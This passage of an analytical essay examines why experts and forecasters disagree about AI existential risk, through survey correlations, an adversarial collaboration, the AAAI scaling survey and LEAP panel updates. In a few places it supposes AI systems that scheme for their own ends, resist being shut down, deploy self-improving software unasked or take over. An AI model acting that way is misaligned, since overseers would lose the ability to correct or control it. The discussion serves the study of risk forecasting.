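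The reported correlations allow a rough test of the argument. People who thought existing methods could produce AGI were less likely to say AGI was too far away to worry about (r = −0.31), and people who said it was too far away were more likely to call the risks overstated (r = 0.33). If the perceived distance of AGI were the only link between doubt about existing methods and lack of concern, the correlation between thinking existing methods could produce AGI and calling the risks overstated would be about −0.10 (−0.31 × 0.33), and the two answers would share only about 1% of their variation.

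Other connections between the two beliefs, such as career, could make the true correlation stronger or weaker, and mathematically it could be anything from −1 to about 0.8. Differences between the career groups' averages would alone produce a correlation of about −0.13, even if the two beliefs were unrelated among people in the same kind of job.

The statement about distance is also a poor measure of when people expect AGI, because it covers worry as well as time. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 could still think it worth worrying about now, and someone who expects it in 2035 could have more urgent worries. The wording therefore probably accounts for part of the statement's correlation with "overstated".

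Some of Field's respondents doubted current methods for reasons that concern control of AI rather than when it will arrive. One wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives. A person who believes that could give a low estimate of catastrophe even if language models became far more capable. Another thought neural networks could never produce AGI but worried about people using them in unsuitable roles, such as direct control of a vehicle. A third complained that people wrongly assume warnings about catastrophe are only about language models. Showing that language models will stall doesn't remove the danger if it comes from the systems that replace them.

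### What the skeptics thought was missing

In the 2023 collaboration, one of the skeptics' main arguments about timing was that AI capable of causing extinction would need fundamental breakthroughs. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the skeptics still thought existing technology was enough to make powerful AI highly likely this century. The skeptics expected AI that exceeds people in every relevant area to take longer.

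Two skeptics said in follow-up interviews that they expected limited gains from training on text, and that they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data much as humans do. Eve, another skeptic, argued that language models only model language and don't scheme for their own ends, which is again a point about goals as much as ability.

Gus thought that moving from "pattern matching" to sentience would take new conceptual breakthroughs, and so did not regard superintelligence by 2100 as inevitable. That alone does little to explain a very low estimate of catastrophe, since someone can deny that superintelligence is inevitable and still think it more likely than not. Gus forecast a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek extinction and a 0.5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Together, these forecasts leave at most about a 3% chance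 that superintelligence arrives by then and would succeed if it sought extinction. Unless Gus considered its arrival very unlikely, most of the optimism must have come from doubting that it would succeed.

Gus's argument also depends on sentience being necessary, which the usual argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume.

Not all the concerned participants believed in scaling, the practice of improving AI by adding computing power and data. Ume didn't think more computation alone would turn existing models into superintelligence, or into a system that could improve itself until it got there. But Ume thought researchers could get there without a fundamental breakthrough by cleverly combining the ingredients they already had, provided that computing power kept growing. Zoe, also in the concerned group, thought the mechanism in current models might come close to human abilities if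 it had extra machinery for long-term planning and more kinds of sensory input.

Survey wording matters here because someone who shares Ume's position would say that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI but that existing methods can produce it. A survey that covered only scaling would count that person as a doubter.

Conditional forecasts can show how much a skeptic's low estimate of catastrophe depends on doubts about AI progress. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely it was that by 2030 an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software better than itself at writing AI software. Ash, a skeptic, thought this 10% likely and put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12% if it happened and about 0.10% if it didn't. Pascal, from the concerned group, thought it 75% likely. If Ash adopted Pascal's 75% and changed nothing else, Ash's overall estimate would rise only from 0.10% to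 about 0.11%. Ash's low estimate evidently doesn't depend on AI failing to reach this milestone by 2030.

### The AAAI survey on scaling

The most widely quoted evidence of doubt comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. A panel of 24 experienced researchers produced its report, AAAI (2025), which was accompanied by a survey of 475 people. Two thirds of the respondents were in academia, and about a fifth were students. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

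*Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, a press article by zohaibahd, presents a doubt about whether scaling will reach AGI as a verdict on the strategy. A respondent who thought scaling had a 20% chance of producing AGI could also reasonably have chosen "unlikely", and 20% would be a large chance of something that might be dangerous. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about (31% chose embodied AI, for example), so the 76% figure may be based on fewer than 475 people.

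Other answers suggest what the doubters thought was missing. Of those who answered, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic rather than patterns learned by a neural network. Three quarters of those who answered questions on embodied AI thought giving AI a body was important for the future of the field. According to The Decoder, the shortcomings the panel saw in current systems included weak long-term planning, poor causal reasoning, and an inability to keep learning or to remember events as people do.

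The survey's published results on ethics and safety include no probability of catastrophe. Respondents named misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%) as pressing ethical challenges, and 77% would prioritise AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. People could hold that preference with almost any estimate of extinction risk. The survey is good evidence that doubt about scaling was common among these researchers in early 2025, but it can't show whether the doubters were less afraid of catastrophe.

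The panel's chapters show that people can doubt present systems and still be concerned about later ones. The chapter on embodied AI says that researchers can't yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but that there is no intrinsic obstacle to doing so. The chapter on ethics and safety points out that five years earlier, most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with statements in plain English. It also calls today's approaches to alignment extremely brittle. If a new method replaced language models, people might lose even this imperfect form of guidance. Someone who expects such a change could give a higher estimate of the danger from general AI because they doubt that present methods will produce it.

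### Believing in AGI without fearing it

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues gives some evidence that expecting AGI is not enough to make people fear AI. Researchers who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks overall, according to Tech Brew (2025).

The comparison is limited because a person can call AGI inevitable while expecting it to come from new methods or in the next century, and a person who sees more benefits than risks may still give extinction a 10% chance. People who are enthusiastic about AI and people who are afraid of it may also both be more willing to believe in AGI. The two groups would then cancel each other out in a correlation, even though both expected AI to become very powerful.

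When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents in that survey for their single greatest worry, 5.1% named hype and 5.4% named public misunderstanding of AI, compared with 3% for existential risk. One respondent was most worried that people fail to see that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Doubters with these worries may see talk of AI catastrophe as adding to the hype or misunderstanding.

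### LeCun, Marcus and Russell

Yann LeCun is the best-known person who both doubts current methods and gives a very low estimate of catastrophe, but the doubt probably doesn't explain the estimate. He argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because predicting text teaches them too little about the physical world. In late 2025 he left Meta for a new company to work on his alternative, world models, which are systems that learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to their own actions. He expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually and is trying to bring that about. He is unworried mainly because he thinks engineers can give such machines safe objectives and guardrails.

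The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubts that scaling neural networks will produce AGI, and wants to combine them with symbolic methods. He nevertheless signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Marcus argues that AI can do serious harm without being generally intelligent, since people can misuse unreliable systems or trust them too much. His doubt about present methods is one of his reasons for concern, though most of the harms he stresses are far less severe than extinction.

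Stuart Russell, who served on the AAAI panel, is critical of scaling and worried about losing control of AI. HackSignal's *AI Researchers Challenge Industry's Compute-Heavy Path to AGI* quotes him as calling the heavy focus on scaling without a deeper understanding of AI systems "misplaced". Field used a passage by Russell as one of the readings meant to explain fears about alignment. These positions are compatible, because not understanding how a system works is a reason to doubt both that making it bigger will be enough to reach general intelligence and that anyone can control it.

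### The doubt in late 2026

Most of this evidence is old by the field's standards. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in summer 2024, and AAAI published its report in March 2025, four months before AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since scored near the maximum on several tests that doubters once cited. One is the original ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Language models did badly on it for years.

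These results count against the prediction that systems built on deep learning would keep failing such tests. They don't settle whether the same methods will reach general intelligence, and the best-known doubters haven't changed their minds. In September 2026, LeCun still rejected language models as a route to human-level intelligence, and Marcus disputed claims that OpenAI's newest flagship model was AGI.

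Doubters can also reply that the recent gains didn't come from scaling alone. Developers now train models to reason through problems at length and surround them with software that manages memory and tools. On this view, the 76% in the AAAI survey may have been right that scaling wasn't enough. But doubters who argue this concede much to Ume, who expected researchers to reach general intelligence by combining and extending existing methods. Their doubt also becomes hard to test, because they can call each successful addition a new method.

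Whether an addition counts as a new method matters little for the catastrophe estimate. If researchers keep finding useful additions within a year or two, a person whose estimate depends on a long wait for new ideas has less reason to expect that wait. LeCun would have much less reason to change his estimate, since he already expects machines to surpass people and thinks engineers can keep them safe.

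## Whether changing a belief changes the estimate

If a person's catastrophe estimate depends on a belief, changing the belief should change the estimate. To test this, researchers have to question the same people before and after something that might change their minds, such as a long argument, a short reading or a surprising year of AI progress.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the skeptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration argued on an online forum and in one-to-one calls. At the start and end, Rosenberg and colleagues recorded the participants' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100.

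| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. In relative terms, though, both medians moved by about a fifth, the concerned group's down and the other group's up.

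Five of the skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed a figure only to correct a typo. Their mean estimate fell while their median rose, so it is hard to say that they moved toward the other side.

In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Three of them cited policy responses. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had shifted and leading figures had signed a statement about the danger. Another went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after considering regulation the EU and US might adopt, which the original forecast had left out.

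These three people, who all cited policy, lowered their estimates by a total of 38 points. That is roughly three quarters of the group's total fall of about 51 points (a mean of 4.6 points across eleven people), and more than half of the total fall came from one person. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often animals went extinct after humans arose, one shifted probability to a kind of AI takeover that the study didn't count, and one gave no reason.

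These explanations are fairly direct evidence that expecting a stronger response from society can lower a person's estimate, but they are self-reports, and the study had no comparison group. The people who changed their estimates also don't seem to have thought this belief was what divided them from the skeptics. In the final survey, no concerned participant named policy responses as their main disagreement with the skeptics, though some skeptics, including Blake, did point to how society would react.

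The skeptics' lack of movement is weaker evidence than it looks. Under Bayes' rule, a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. The same arithmetic gives them at most a 0.5% chance of reaching the concerned group's 20%. A consistent skeptic would have expected to finish the project close to where they began, even if their estimate depended heavily on beliefs that new evidence could change.

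Mixed results are also common in other adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who described their experience of them reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

### Whether the two sides understood each other

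The two groups seem to have mostly understood each other's arguments, which makes misunderstanding a less likely reason for their failure to agree. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with a member of the other group in which they summarised each other's views. At the end of the project, everyone listed the three best arguments for each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the arguments participants listed for the other side mostly matched those the other side had listed for itself.

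Both groups wrote that the skeptics' case rests on the claims that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people are likely to keep AI under control. They also agreed that the concerned group's case includes rapid recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and developers' incentives to be careless. Blake, a skeptic arguing the concerned side, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

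The lists differed in places. The skeptics argued that there is too little evidence that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for such dangerous systems. A few concerned participants mentioned these arguments when summarising the skeptics' case, but neither was a main theme. Yet the two groups' forecasts are especially far apart on whether AI will intentionally cause extinction this century and on when it will displace people as the main force in the world. The concerned participants may have had the weakest understanding of the skeptics' views on the questions that divided the groups most.

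The skeptics put much more weight than the concerned group on the precautionary argument that people should be very careful about terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. A skeptic can fully accept that argument without changing their estimate, because it concerns what to do about a risk rather than how large the risk is.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding and lack of engagement "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer. They judged the match by comparing the lists themselves, and a stricter test would have had outside judges guess which side wrote each summary. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. The researchers also acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

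### An hour at Harvard

People who have heard little about AI risk may be easier to persuade than those who have already argued about it at length. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The table compares the estimates that 89 people gave before and after the event.

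| How much people had already heard | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits one person who had heard nothing before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Still, 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

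There was no control group, and people who have just heard someone argue for a high number may feel pressure to give one, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the average change is too high. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

Before the event, familiarity and estimates were not significantly correlated. Afterwards the correlation was −0.25, because newcomers had raised their estimates the most. Field's survey of AI experts found a link of about the same strength in the opposite direction, where more familiar experts were slightly more concerned. If an hour's discussion can produce a correlation of this size, a similar one in a survey could reflect what people had recently heard and from whom.

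The question assumed largely unimpeded development, so the hope of regulation that led some of the concerned group to change their estimates in 2023 should have had little effect on these answers. The audience presumably changed its mind about something else, perhaps how hard alignment is or how powerful AI could become, but the survey had no questions about either. It shows that estimates can rise after a persuasive event, but not which belief was responsible.

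### Readings assigned at random

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* addresses the lack of a control group by randomly assigning each AI expert one of four readings. One was Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about technologies other than AI. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The control group read a WIRED article about AI that avoids AGI and existential risk.

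Ratings of the survey's statements shifted slightly toward concern after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect. He suggests that participants resisted change because their worldviews are robust, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion.

With 87 people left after the readings, each reading had about 22 readers. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on the five-point scale. Suppose a person's answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8, which is plausible for a question repeated within minutes. The change between them then has a standard deviation of

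1.19 × √[2 × (1 − 0.8)] ≈ 0.75 points

and the difference in average change between two groups of 22 has a standard error of 0.75 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.23 points. To have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.64 points here. Combining the three warnings and comparing them with the WIRED article would reduce this to about half a point.

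Field's own explanation of skepticism predicts a smaller effect. If people call the risks overstated because they are unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, his correlation of −0.23 implies that each step up his familiarity scale lowers their agreement with that claim by about 0.2 points. A reading that moved someone up two steps, from never having heard of the idea to knowing a little about it, would lower their agreement by about 0.4 points. His experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a change of that size. Detecting a 0.2-point difference between two readings would take about 220 people per reading, ten times as many as he had.

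Some participants also found the readings unconvincing. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating naively from a graph. A reading that doesn't change a belief can't show whether changing that belief would change the estimate.

AI Impacts tried risk arguments on a larger group of about 570 people, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary. When the arguments came with counterarguments, participants lowered their estimates of existential risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise them, and the average increase was 1.3%. Both the first estimates and the size of the changes depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. If AI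 Impacts didn't assign people to versions of the survey at random, differences between the groups could explain shifts this small.

A better experiment would measure the belief as well as the estimate. Suppose a randomly assigned article raises readers' average probability that AIs would resist being switched off by 10 points and their average catastrophe estimate by 2. If the article affected the estimate only through that belief, each one-point rise in the belief would raise the estimate by 0.2 points on average. That condition is hard to meet, because an alarming article might also make readers more pessimistic about governments or put them in a gloomy mood. Using several articles with different arguments for the same belief would help, since their side effects would probably differ.

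### When AI outran the forecasts

AI progress since 2022 has changed many people's expectations outside of any experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is well suited to showing whether estimates of catastrophe changed too, because it surveys the same people repeatedly over three years.

In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how answers changed among people who responded both times.

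| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, April–May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. If this gap explains why experts are more worried than superforecasters, the two groups' catastrophe estimates should also have moved closer together.

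That comparison requires catastrophe estimates from both dates. LEAP asked about AI catastrophe in its next survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute published those results without any earlier estimates from the panel. The surveys therefore show that the panel's expectations of AI's impact rose, but not whether its estimates of catastrophe rose too.

In the 2026 answers, the experts' median estimates for catastrophe by 2100 were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. On those figures, someone who shifts 10 points of probability from slow to rapid progress should raise their estimate by only 0.8 points. Such a change could easily go unnoticed in a panel where many people give round numbers. A question with an earlier deadline would be more sensitive in relative terms. For catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under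 rapid progress, a factor of 12.5, compared with five for 2100.

A large change in expected progress with no change in estimates would be much more informative. It would mean either that near-term progress has little effect on the estimates or that something else lowered them at the same time. The second is realistic because the release of GPT-4 in 2023 made AI look more capable and also prompted some of the political attention that reassured concerned participants. A panel survey could separate the two explanations by repeatedly asking how likely rapid progress is, and how likely catastrophe is with and without it. If participants raise their probability of rapid progress but lower both conditional estimates, their overall estimate could stay the same even though it still depends on progress.

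The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises provide a rough version of this test. Between their first and last forecasts, their median estimates rose for both powerful planning systems by 2070 and the overall risk. This fits the idea that faster progress makes people more worried, but the rise in the first estimate should have multiplied the overall risk by only about 1.2, and the overall risk more than tripled. Their median for disempowerment also fell by more than half, which should have lowered the overall risk. Some of these changes may come from the superforecasters who joined partway through.

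Comparing separate panels is riskier still. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave 10%, even when they assumed rapid progress. The panels were made up of different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried while AI advanced faster than expected. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, while LEAP draws on AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

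Dropouts can mislead in the same way within one panel. If 60 members give 2% and 40 give 20%, the mean is 9.2%. If, a year later, 20 of the members who gave 20% have left and everyone who remains has raised their estimate by half, the mean is 9.75%, almost unchanged. Reporting only people who answered both times, as LEAP did for expected impact, avoids this problem, though those who stay may still differ from those who leave.

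A question's wording also has to stay the same and mean what readers think it means. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of early results after readers found an error involving a question that asked people to predict the panel's judgment.

Most of the near-term questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers in 2030. Its 22 participants wrote down how the answers should change their estimates, so asking them again would show whether they change their minds as they predicted. Even a clear answer may not settle how a participant should change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried person may have imagined it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may have imagined something harmless that only technically met the definition. If the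 event falls between the two, both could reasonably say that it wasn't what they had in mind.
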